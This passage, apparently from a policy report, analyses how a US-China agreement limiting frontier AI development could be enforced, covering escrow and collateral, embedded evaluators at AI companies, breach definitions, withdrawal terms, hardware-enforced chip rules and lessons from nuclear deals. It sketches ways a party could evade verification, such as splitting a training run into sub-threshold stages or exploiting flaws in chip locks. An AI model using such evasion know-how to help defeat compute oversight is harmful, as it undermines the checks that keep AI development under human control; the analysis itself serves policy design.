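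By the time the last shipment arrived in December 2013, Russia had earned about $17 billion, compared with an original estimate of $12 billion. If the United States had taken a month's fuel at the full rate and refused to pay, Russia would have lost about $85 million at the average price, or 0.5% of the total. The United States paid only for fuel it had received. Each delivery had value even if no more followed, because its uranium could no longer be used in a weapon without being enriched again.

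Russia could dilute uranium in facilities it mostly already had, and the diluted uranium had a ready market. The plutonium agreement, by contrast, required the United States to spend billions on a plant before it could dispose of any plutonium.

The uranium deal still had problems where payment did not follow delivery. USEC did not pay for the natural uranium in the fuel on the same terms as the enrichment work, and American producers feared that selling this uranium would depress their market. Russia suspended shipments in 1998. Under a settlement in March 1999, the US government paid $325 million for the natural uranium delivered in the previous two years, and Western companies contracted to buy later supplies.

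Few obligations in an AI agreement fit this pattern as well as the uranium deal did. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, but a month without a secret training run produces nothing they can measure. The uranium deal was also easier because it exchanged a product for cash when Russia badly needed money, rather than one kind of restraint for another. Chip deliveries come closest, since a seller could release a batch after each successful inspection.

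### Who could hold collateral, and what it could be

Collateral is something of value that a party loses if it breaks the deal. In escrow, a third party holds the asset and releases it when the agreed conditions are met. Two companies can usually take a dishonest holder to court, but no court can compel two great powers. They need a holder that neither can easily pressure, such as the central bank of a third country or the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based institution that serves central banks. They could also divide the deposit among three holders and require two to agree before anyone is paid.

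If no third party is acceptable to both rivals, each could hold something belonging to the other. This is quicker to arrange, but either could seize what it holds on a pretext. Paying forfeited deposits to the victim of a breach creates a similar danger, because a side could then profit from a false accusation. Forfeited money should therefore go elsewhere, for example to a fund that neither side controls.

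Money is the easiest asset to value, but the amounts could be enormous. In the earlier model, a side with a 0.8 chance of winning after cheating expects 1.08 from defection and 1 from mutual compliance, so its deposit must exceed 0.08. If mutual compliance is worth $1 trillion to that side, the deposit must exceed $80 billion. Raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 increases this minimum to $440 billion. A government that expected victory to give it lasting dominance might not be deterred by any sum, since it could hope to take the money back after winning.

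Money held abroad is also vulnerable to people outside the agreement. During the uranium purchase, a Swiss trading company with claims against Russia was trying to seize Russian property in several countries. In June 2000 President Clinton issued an order shielding assets connected with the purchase against such claims. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank reserves. China would have to consider whether its deposit under an AI agreement could be frozen in a dispute over Taiwan.

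Chips are closer to the subject of the agreement but make unreliable collateral. With the four-year life assumed earlier, $1 billion of chips in a warehouse is worth $500 million after two years, while the temptation to cheat may have grown. Chips released to their buyer can no longer serve as collateral, and they increase the buyer's capacity for a breakout. A schedule of future deliveries avoids the need to store chips, but it deters cheating only as long as the buyer still needs the next batch.

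Access to cloud computing or advanced models is useful as collateral because a supplier can cut it off within hours, but it becomes less valuable for this purpose as the customer finds substitutes. Access also must not be restricted over unrelated disputes. If China expects more measures like Washington's November 2026 restrictions even when it complies, the threat of losing access gives it no reason to comply.

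### The escrow in the Algiers Accords

Governments that deeply distrust each other have used escrow successfully. In January 1981 Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage, and the United States had frozen about $12 billion in Iranian assets. Neither government would release what it held before the other did. The Algiers Accords, signed on 19 January with Algeria as mediator, placed the money with an escrow holder that both could accept.

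The United States moved $7.955 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The hostages flew out of Iran on 20 January. Once Algeria certified their departure, the Bank of England could release the money. About $3.67 billion repaid Iranian debts to banks, $1.42 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed debts, and Iran received the remaining $2.87 billion.

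This escrow depended on one event that nobody could plausibly dispute, the departure of 52 known people. An AI agreement requires compliance for years, and the evidence may be ambiguous. The holder would have to rely on a body such as Daley's joint secretariat to decide whether a breach had occurred. If the secretariat deadlocks, the deposit stays in escrow, so a country that cheats may only need to block a decision.

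A second account under the accords lasted much longer and worked less smoothly. Iran agreed to put $1 billion of its released assets into a security account in the Netherlands to pay American companies and citizens who won claims against Iran before a tribunal in The Hague. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to refill the account. The balance fell below that level in late 1992, and Iran failed to restore it. In December 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran was obliged to do so, but it could not force Iran to pay. The original deposit was good security because Iran had already given up control of it, but the promise to add more depended on Iran's continued willingness, like any part of a deal without collateral.

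### Matched pledges between AI companies

AI companies have tried to coordinate through public promises, without deposits or an agreed timetable. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, though no one else took a matching step. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

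On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a less burdensome promise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company that day, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A company can host evaluators without stopping a training run, and it can end their access later. Hosting them does reveal secrets, but to the evaluators rather than to the competitor.

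The companies had already tried a smaller version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the testing organisation access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, got that company's approval for any confidential details METR wanted to publish, and then wrote one public report. METR acted rather like an escrow holder for information, since each company could disclose secrets to it without revealing them to the other three.

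Anthropic has carried out a substantial part of the September commitment. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could challenge in public. Other evaluators had less access, and those in the lowest of three planned tiers would need permission to publish.

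On 5 November METR published its first results under this arrangement, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions reduce what Anthropic risks by going first, but outsiders have to take more of the assessment on trust.

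OpenAI acted later and offered less. On 22 September it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November it announced the assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors.

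The terms vary. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, but may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

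Transluce has published the conditions of its access to OpenAI in detail. Its staff have six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that are used only internally. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will report which requests OpenAI refused, and the two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

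By early December, OpenAI had taken a real step but not the matching one. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Altman's promise had no deadline, though, so it is harder to say that OpenAI had broken it. Mowshowitz thinks the company may be retreating to the weaker commitment it made in the September White House accord, in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but he hopes the pilot will lead to more.

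The two companies also never settled what independence means. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, although Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Even if both companies admitted the same number of evaluators, the evaluators might not be equally free to criticise them.

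The mismatch probably does Anthropic little harm, since it can narrow METR's access again and OpenAI has not received Anthropic's secrets. The same vagueness would be much more dangerous in a promise to pause. To make such a promise enforceable even by reputation, the companies would have to specify which work stops, on what date, and who confirms it. METR could be a candidate to confirm the pause, since both companies have agreed to let it in, but it would need the right to publish, without either company's approval, whether each had stopped.

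## Deciding what follows a breach or a withdrawal

Deposits and matched steps limit how much one side can lose if the other cheats. The two sides still have to agree on what counts as cheating, who decides whether it has happened, and what the injured side may do next. If they don't agree on these questions in advance, the side that has spent more on compliance will have to settle them when it is already vulnerable.

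### Defining a significant breach

By default, international law lets a government suspend or end a two-party treaty after a "material breach" by the other side. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines this as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Each government judges for itself which provisions are essential. In Daley's reference case, the United States could ignore a late record from China one year and call the same lapse a material breach the next year, when it wanted better terms.

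A numerical definition removes that pretext, so it mainly limits hold-up. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

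If the agreement defines a significant breach numerically, a party can also work out how much it can cheat without committing one. Suppose Daley's parties set their training threshold at 10^25 operations and define a significant breach as an undeclared run of more than 10^24. A laboratory could train one model in eleven secret stages of 9 × 10^23 operations each, using almost 10^25 operations in total without committing a significant breach. The definition should therefore add up all undeclared computing over a period such as a year.

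It should also cover refusals of access, because otherwise a party that cheated could block the visit that would establish the number. Given the experience with Iraq, however, a drafter would do better to make refusal a separate offence with its own penalty than to treat it as proof of a secret run.

### A forum for ambiguous evidence

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects a violation notifies the other, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they based the procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If doubts remain, an Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The short deadlines are meant to limit breakout, since a government that is cheating gains more the longer the dispute lasts.

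The council is the weak point because each country could block inspections of its own territory. It starts with only two members, the United States and China, and can order an inspection only by consensus. The inspection and dispute articles also set no deadline for the council's deliberations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours.

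Two rivals could get a similar effect by giving each other a fixed number of inspections a year that the host cannot refuse. The number needs a limit because a government could otherwise use repeated visits to disrupt a rival's laboratories or learn how they work. Scher and colleagues cap inspections at 20 a year in each country.

### Graduated responses

Even a fast forum will sometimes be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country commits a breach in a given year. Inspectors raise an alarm in 80% of the years with a breach and in 5% of the years without one. When they do raise an alarm, the chance that it is real is:

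(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

If the agreement ended at the first alarm, more than a third of such endings would punish an honest country. If a second, independent check with the same error rates had to confirm the alarm, 97% of endings would follow a real breach. But the two checks together would confirm only 64% of real breaches, and the second would take time that a cheating country could use.

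Graduated responses match the penalty to the evidence. After one alarm, the accused country might accept extra monitoring, which burdens an honest country fairly little and hinders a cheating one. Heavier penalties would follow once a breach was confirmed. This limits breakout, because the other country can act before it is certain of a breach, and limits hold-up, because neither country can threaten to end the whole agreement over a minor lapse.

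A country may decide that cheating is worth a small penalty. As with a deposit, the penalty must be larger when inspectors may miss the breach. One option is to set a penalty that removes the advantage gained by cheating. For example, a country caught after three weeks of secret training could have to idle the same cluster for six weeks. If inspectors catch half of all such runs, this cancels the time gained on average. But the country's researchers would still know what they had learned, and nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy of the model.

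Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can recover from a violation that has not given the offender too large a lead. The offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. Aarne and Petrie also think this might fail, because a party that discovers one secret data centre may wonder how many others there are.

The most severe response in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a "protective action", which can mean sabotaging a data centre by hacking or destroying it by military force. A country that takes this action must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and they argue that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one.

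The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe between two nuclear powers. A government looking for a pretext to attack could also cite the clause allowing military force, and it would then sit on the council that reviewed its conduct. Daley's agreement requires only warning of large training runs, so it can reasonably leave out military force.

### Snapback

A snapback clause restores suspended penalties without a new agreement. Suppose the United States relaxes its chip export controls in return for China accepting monitoring. If American inspectors later report a significant breach, the controls return after, say, 30 days unless both governments agree to keep them suspended. China cannot block their return by withholding its consent, just as no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

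The clause mainly protects a side that gives up its leverage first, in case the other side then defects. It adds less to a strictly two-party agreement, because Washington could reimpose its own controls anyway. It is more useful for committing allies that make chips or chip-making equipment to restore theirs, since their governments might otherwise hesitate to give up the trade again. China would presumably want a matching right to restore its own restrictions, such as those on rare-earth exports.

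A government that wants to leave for unrelated reasons can abuse snapback, or threaten to during a renegotiation, by making a weak accusation and blaming the other side for the collapse. The drafter could require a technical finding from the joint secretariat first, but if the secretariat needs both governments' consent, the accused regains its veto. Alternatively, either side could trigger the clause alone but forfeit part of its deposit if an independent panel later finds the accusation baseless.

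### Notice of withdrawal and fixed terms

A country can also withdraw openly. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it requires 12 months' notice. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental change in circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that one such change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

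Finke examined the exit terms of eight sets of treaties and found that none defined when the parties had achieved their purpose and could stop. The terms mainly regulate withdrawal by a dissatisfied state.

| Agreement or proposal | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty | 6 months |
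| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after an initial 3 years |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months, with surrender of AI chips |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.)

Finke bases the four months on how long it takes to build a data centre. If an outsider acquires enough chips to match the members' limit, the members need to be able to leave before the outsider can use those chips, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

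A notice period gives the remaining party time to prepare, which limits breakout. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), withdrawal clauses in environmental treaties likewise insure each member against changed circumstances, while long notice periods discourage sudden opportunism.

A notice period protects the other party only if the withdrawing party keeps complying until it ends. But the withdrawing party, like a party in the last round of a repeated exchange, no longer has future cooperation to lose. The agreement should therefore keep the withdrawing party's deposit locked and increase inspections until the notice period ends.

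A party can comply fully during a notice period and still prepare for what the agreement forbids. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired two years later. During those two years, Japanese designers worked on the Yamato battleships, which displaced nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. An AI laboratory could also use a notice period to write code and prepare data for a forbidden training run.

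North Korea abused a notice period in another way. It gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day remained. An AI agreement should require the full notice period to restart if a party revives a suspended withdrawal.

The right to leave also gives members bargaining power. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* raises the possibility that dominant members use withdrawal to force changes in an organisation, because the others fear losing them. One remedy is to penalise leaving. Huysmans and Crombez mention a financial penalty as an alternative to a notice period, and Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to hand over or disable its AI chips.

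An exit cost can also worsen hold-up. In the earlier example, A gained 5 when it could recover 30 of the 60 it had spent if it left, but would lose 10 if it could recover nothing. A heavy exit cost for A moves it towards that loss. If both sides face the same exit cost, their shares stay the same, but surrendering chips is a larger loss for the country that has more of them. A great power is also unlikely to hand over its chips just after deciding to leave.

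A fixed term lets both sides leave without accusing each other. Finke proposes five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The side that values the agreement less can demand concessions for renewing it if it expires by default, but has to offer concessions to change it if it continues by default.

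### Keeping the capacity to resume

The response to a breach depends on how quickly the victim can start work again. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, a government that expected the contest to end in about a year could tolerate six months between a breach and the response. If detection takes 58 days, about four months remain to reassemble staff, reconnect chips and restart training.

A government that keeps its chips, power supply and research team together can respond much faster. This limits breakout and weakens hold-up, because a rival's threat to leave is less frightening. But the same chips and staff would let that government break out first.

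The two sides could reduce that danger by keeping idle chips in monitored buildings, with seals that immediately report any opening. If a restart takes either side a month and the seals reveal it on the first day, neither gains much by moving first. This works only for declared chips, so the parties would still need a way to find hidden ones.

### What research on treaty design has found

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) that 70% of a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty collection had a withdrawal clause. Some of these agreements were among the 19% that had an escape clause, which lets a party set aside an obligation without leaving. Only 13 of the 234 agreements had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. Koremenos argues that conditions such as notice periods stop states from using this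 flexibility opportunistically. Finke's four months would be longer than only about 28% of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in 2010.

According to Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, states limit an agreement's duration more often when they are more uncertain about the future and more averse to risk, and less often when doing so is more burdensome.

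AI is an extreme case of uncertainty, so this work supports a fixed term with renegotiation. It is a good guide to what negotiators will accept but a much weaker one to what restrains a great power, because most of the agreements studied concern matters like investment or the environment, where breaking the terms offers no chance of lasting dominance.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) is closer to the problem because it concerns enemies. It measures how long peace lasted following 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. Enemies may write detailed agreements only when peace is already likely, so Fortna controlled for other influences, such as the cost of the war and whether one side had clearly won. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees by third parties and joint commissions for settling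 disputes all appeared to help.

Joint commissions apply most directly to two AI rivals, and they are some evidence for Daley's secretariat. Slow connections between groups of chips are roughly equivalent to a demilitarised zone, because they make a forbidden training run slower and easier to notice. Peacekeepers and guarantors do not apply, because no outside force could restrain the United States or China. A secret training run is also harder to detect than renewed fighting, which is obvious at once.

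Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) seems more discouraging. It examines 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, of which only about 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. Negotiations succeeded when an outside power promised to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. Walter's explanation is that the two sides have to disarm and share one state, so whichever disarms first can't defend itself against the other.

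Walter's argument does not fully apply to the United States and China, because neither would have to give up its army or nuclear weapons, and in Daley's case both would keep their chips. If it did, an agreement without a guarantor would have little chance. The argument applies much more strongly to an agreement under which a country gives up its ability to resume AI development. It is a reason to keep that ability or to look for a substitute for the guarantor.

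### How chips could enforce the terms

One proposed substitute is the flexHEG, which can block forbidden work on an AI chip. Its security processor, the guarantee processor, shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could be given the power to set the flexHEG's rules.

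Aarne and Petrie suggest that, during assembly, the manufacturer build into each chip the digital keys of the states that must approve any change to its rules. A new rule, such as a lower training threshold, would take effect only if all of these states had signed it. Each version of the rules would last for a limited time, perhaps three months, measured by an onboard clock. If the owner had not installed a newer version by then, the chip would lock. This would prevent an owner from avoiding a stricter rule by never updating.

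Expiry also means that all the chips stop if negotiations over the next version fail. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the current version. But an approver might agree to a stricter version, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in a hidden data centre. They suggest making chips report which version they are running, and storing each approver's signing key in a device that numbers every signature so that it cannot approve two conflicting versions.

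With only two approvers, there is no compromise between requiring one signature for an extension and requiring all of them. If one signature is enough, either country can keep the old rules in force for itself. If a majority is required, both countries must sign, and either can stop everyone's chips by refusing.

A larger group could vote instead. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a country needs four votes to block it. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives three, but that leaves the seven votes needed to pass the change.) Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto anyway, because other countries could otherwise pass a rule that slowed down one country's chips.

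Some of these problems disappear if the rules can only loosen, an arrangement Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet. In its simplest form, the rules have no expiry date, so owners install a new version only if it allows them to do more. Neither side can then demand concessions by threatening to tighten the rules. But the first version has to be very strict, perhaps banning all large jobs except approved ones, and nobody can force owners to repair a security flaw.

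A ratchet fits badly with a compute threshold, which would have to fall as training methods improve.

An operating licence gives more direct control. A chip works only while it has a current, digitally signed permission, and the licensing authority can disable it by not renewing that permission. This would help with chips that a government claims to have lost, because the authority could refuse to license them wherever they were.

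A chip cannot enforce every term. It can count operations, but a request to find weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a practical system to combine a few automatic bans with reports that the other side can verify. Scher and Thiergart think developers might also train AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

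### Verification-based and ruleset-based agreements

Aarne and Petrie generally prefer verification-based agreements to ruleset-based ones, even though ruleset-based agreements sound safer. Under a verification-based agreement, hardware and inspectors report violations but do not prevent them, whereas under a ruleset-based agreement the chips themselves block forbidden work.

Their main reason is that when verification reveals a breach, the victim still has unrestricted chips and can start racing immediately. This keeps the first defector's chance of winning fairly close to even. Under a ruleset, however, a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions can use its chips freely while its rival's remain locked. The rival has to discover the breach and then learn how to remove the restrictions from its own chips. The cheat can also refuse to approve further updates, which stops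 the rival's chips altogether.

How serious a breach is depends on the flaw it exploits. If the cheating party has to open and alter each device by hand, it will progress slowly and inspectors may notice. A software flaw could let it unlock huge numbers of chips almost at once.

Under a verification agreement, both sides keep large amounts of computing power that they could switch to forbidden work at any moment, so one breach could start a very fast and dangerous race. In Aarne and Petrie's payoff formula, a more dangerous race also gives each side more reason not to start it, but relying on this is risky.

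A ruleset largely prevents such a sudden collapse. A country that wants to leave openly has to produce new chips without the restrictions, and no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Its rival would have time to react.

The choice between relying on verification and relying on the chips' rules involves comparing two probabilities. One is the chance that inspectors are too slow, so that a breach gives the cheat a decisive head start. The other is the chance that either side finds a secret way around the chips' rules. Nobody can estimate either probability well yet. If they were equal, verification would be better, because the victim of a breach would still have working chips with which to respond.

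Aarne and Petrie would change their minds if a very short violation could cause a catastrophe or give the cheat a decisive advantage, because the victim's freedom to respond would then come too late and preventing the violation would matter more. If verification is nearly real-time, the cheat might have to complete the decisive act within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find especially plausible in 2025. Their preference is therefore weaker if verification takes weeks. In the earlier example, detection takes 58 days, so a cheat would not need nearly so sudden a breakthrough.

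### When a veto becomes a tool for hold-up

A government that can disable its rival's chips can demand something in return for leaving them on. Aarne and Petrie see this partly as an advantage. They suggest that a mutual veto could give the trailing country leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology. Scher and colleagues list similar options for making withdrawal harder, including chips that need continuing approval from several countries and switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

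To see what such a veto could be worth, suppose that A's chips produce $3 billion of value a week and B's produce $1 billion. If the two sides split the gain from keeping the chips running equally, as in the earlier hold-up examples, A would have to pay B the following amounts:

| Arrangement | A's weekly payment to B |
|---|---|
| Only B can disable the other side's chips | $1.5 billion |
| Each side can disable the other's | $1 billion |
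| Each can disable the other's, but uses worth 80% of the value continue | $200 million |

A veto for both sides isn't neutral, because the side with more chips loses more when the chips stop. If A has more chips, B could withhold its signature until A gives it money, accepts more inspections, or changes its policy on Taiwan. This kind of hold-up breaks no rule if the agreement lets each side withhold its signature for any reason.

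The last row of the table shows the value of what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset. Under this ruleset, when the current rules expire, the chips return to a restricted set of permitted uses instead of locking completely. Small clusters could run anything, and large ones could still run models that the parties had already declared safe. A refusal to sign would then halt frontier research, but hospitals and businesses would keep the AI services they already use. Aarne and Petrie warn that early versions of the technology might not be able to do this.

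They also suggest letting a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running, so that nobody could disable it without the consent of all of them. This protects well against hold-up in a large group. Between two rivals, however, China could always license its own chips, so the licence would no longer restrain it. A third country or an international body could hold a third key, with two of the three needed to renew a licence, but each rival would then have to trust the third holder not to side with the other.

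The design of the hardware matters as much as the voting rule. Aarne and Petrie consider having each side build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since each would try hard to make the enclosures secure. They advise against having each side build the other's guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism could let its designer restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways. A country that accepted a processor with such a flaw could lose control of its data centres without having agreed to any veto.

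## Checking the design against deals where one side performed first

Several governments have disarmed, paid or opened their facilities before the other side had finished its part of a bargain, though none has yet held a veto over a rival's chips. Three cases are useful to someone negotiating an AI agreement: the 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea, the 2015 agreement with Iran, and the promises that the United States and China made each other about hacking and trade. The ledger below lists, for each case, who did what and when, what nobody could undo, what inspectors found, who broke or left the deal, and what each side had lost or kept.

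### North Korea's plutonium freeze

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze five facilities that could together produce plutonium for weapons: a small working reactor, two larger unfinished ones, a fuel factory and a plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons, by a target date of 2003. It also promised to arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium founded by the United States, South Korea and Japan, was to build the reactors and buy the oil.

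| | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Performed | Froze the five facilities by late November 1994 and kept them frozen for eight years | Delivered oil from January 1995 to late 2002; began pouring reactor foundations in August 2002 |
| Could not undo | The decay of the two unfinished reactors | The oil delivered and the money spent |
| Inspectors found | The freeze in place, with gaps in the records of equipment and waste | Nobody inspected them, but late deliveries were obvious |
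| Broke or left | Pursued uranium enrichment in secret, then restarted its reactor in January 2003 | Stopped the oil in November 2002 and ended the reactor project in 2006 |
| Lost or kept | Kept the small reactor and its used fuel; lost the larger reactors | Lost the money; gained eight years without new plutonium from the frozen sites |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, sealed equipment, ran cameras and made some visits at less than an hour's notice. GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998) reports that the agency was confident the freeze was holding. But the agency could not account for all the parts made for the unfinished reactors, and North Korea would not let it install instruments on waste tanks that held evidence of past plutonium production.

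North Korea openly prepared for the deal to fail. It told the inspectors that it had to keep its plutonium-separating machinery in working order in case the agreement collapsed, and they let North Korea run it briefly each month. Staff also maintained the small reactor. The reactor was running again the month after North Korea expelled the inspectors, which surprised many analysts, according to *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016). American technicians had spent years and millions of dollars sealing the reactor's corroding used fuel in new containers, but the fuel stayed in North Korea, which extracted the plutonium from it in 2003.

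Nobody maintained the two larger reactors, and by 2007 they were probably beyond repair. The smaller of the two had been within a year of completion in 1994, by its operators' account, and could have produced enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year, compared with one at most from the working reactor. The most lasting gain from the freeze therefore came from deterioration that the agreement did not require. A long halt to AI training could have a similar effect, since idle chips become obsolete within a few years.

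### Late oil and later reactors

KEDO depended on contributions that national legislatures approved each year. From 1996 to mid-1999, it met the annual October deadline for delivering oil to North Korea only once, according to GAO's *Status of Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea* (1999). In some months it delivered nothing, and in October 1996 it delivered more than a fifth of the annual amount. North Korea asked for fixed dates, and in February 1999 KEDO gave it a provisional timetable for the first time, warning that the dates depended on funding.

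The oil was also hard to track after delivery. Meters at seven power and heating plants recorded how much oil each plant burned, but power cuts interfered with them, and KEDO could not monitor oil in storage or on its way to the plants. The State Department saw some evidence that North Korea had diverted perhaps 5% of the oil, or about 25,000 tonnes a year.

The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO signed the main construction contract in December 1999, five years after the agreement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. By June 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) was reporting that completion was unlikely until well after 2010. KEDO's members had argued over how to share the cost. Congress and Japan had also withheld money after North Korea tested a long-range missile in August 1998, although the agreement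 did not limit missiles.

These delays also postponed North Korea's obligations. It did not have to allow full inspection of its past nuclear activities until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete. From 1995 the IAEA warned that the evidence it would need might be lost by then. An AI agreement that tied one country's disclosures to the other's construction schedule would run the same risk, because training records are lost and staff leave sooner than used reactor fuel disappears.

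The United States contributed $405 million to KEDO between 1995 and 2004 (Manyin 2005, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*). South Korea paid for most of the reactor project, contributing $1.13 billion of the $1.56 billion KEDO had spent when it ended the project. The planned total was $4.6 billion. North Korea refused to return construction equipment worth about $44.5 million. South Korea lost the most money but did not control the decision to suspend construction, which it had been reluctant to do in 2003 when Washington was calling for it. Allies that supplied chips or money for an AI agreement could be in the same position.

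Christopher Lawrence argues in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) that the reactors were meant to solve a commitment problem. The United States was dealing with North Korea mainly because of its plutonium, so if North Korea gave the plutonium up, it could not be sure that better relations would last. Ordinary power stations would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to the grid. Lawrence thinks both governments chose light-water reactors because North Korea could not run them without continual Western help, which would tie the countries together for decades. American critics saw the reactors as a bribe, which made them politically difficult to fund.

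Lawrence relies partly on interviews with American negotiators, who may remember the design as more deliberate than it was. If he is right, though, the delay withheld the part of the deal that was supposed to make American promises believable, and a count of the tonnes of oil that arrived late would not show this.

### The enrichment dispute and the collapse

Highly enriched uranium offers a second route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework's freeze did not cover enrichment, but the agreement required North Korea to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment.

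In October 2002 the United States announced that a senior North Korean official had admitted to a secret enrichment programme after an American envoy confronted him with evidence (Kerr 2002, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*). North Korea later denied making the admission. In March 2003 President Bush said that the United States had honoured its side of the agreement and North Korea had not (Nautilus Institute, *DPRK Briefing Book*).

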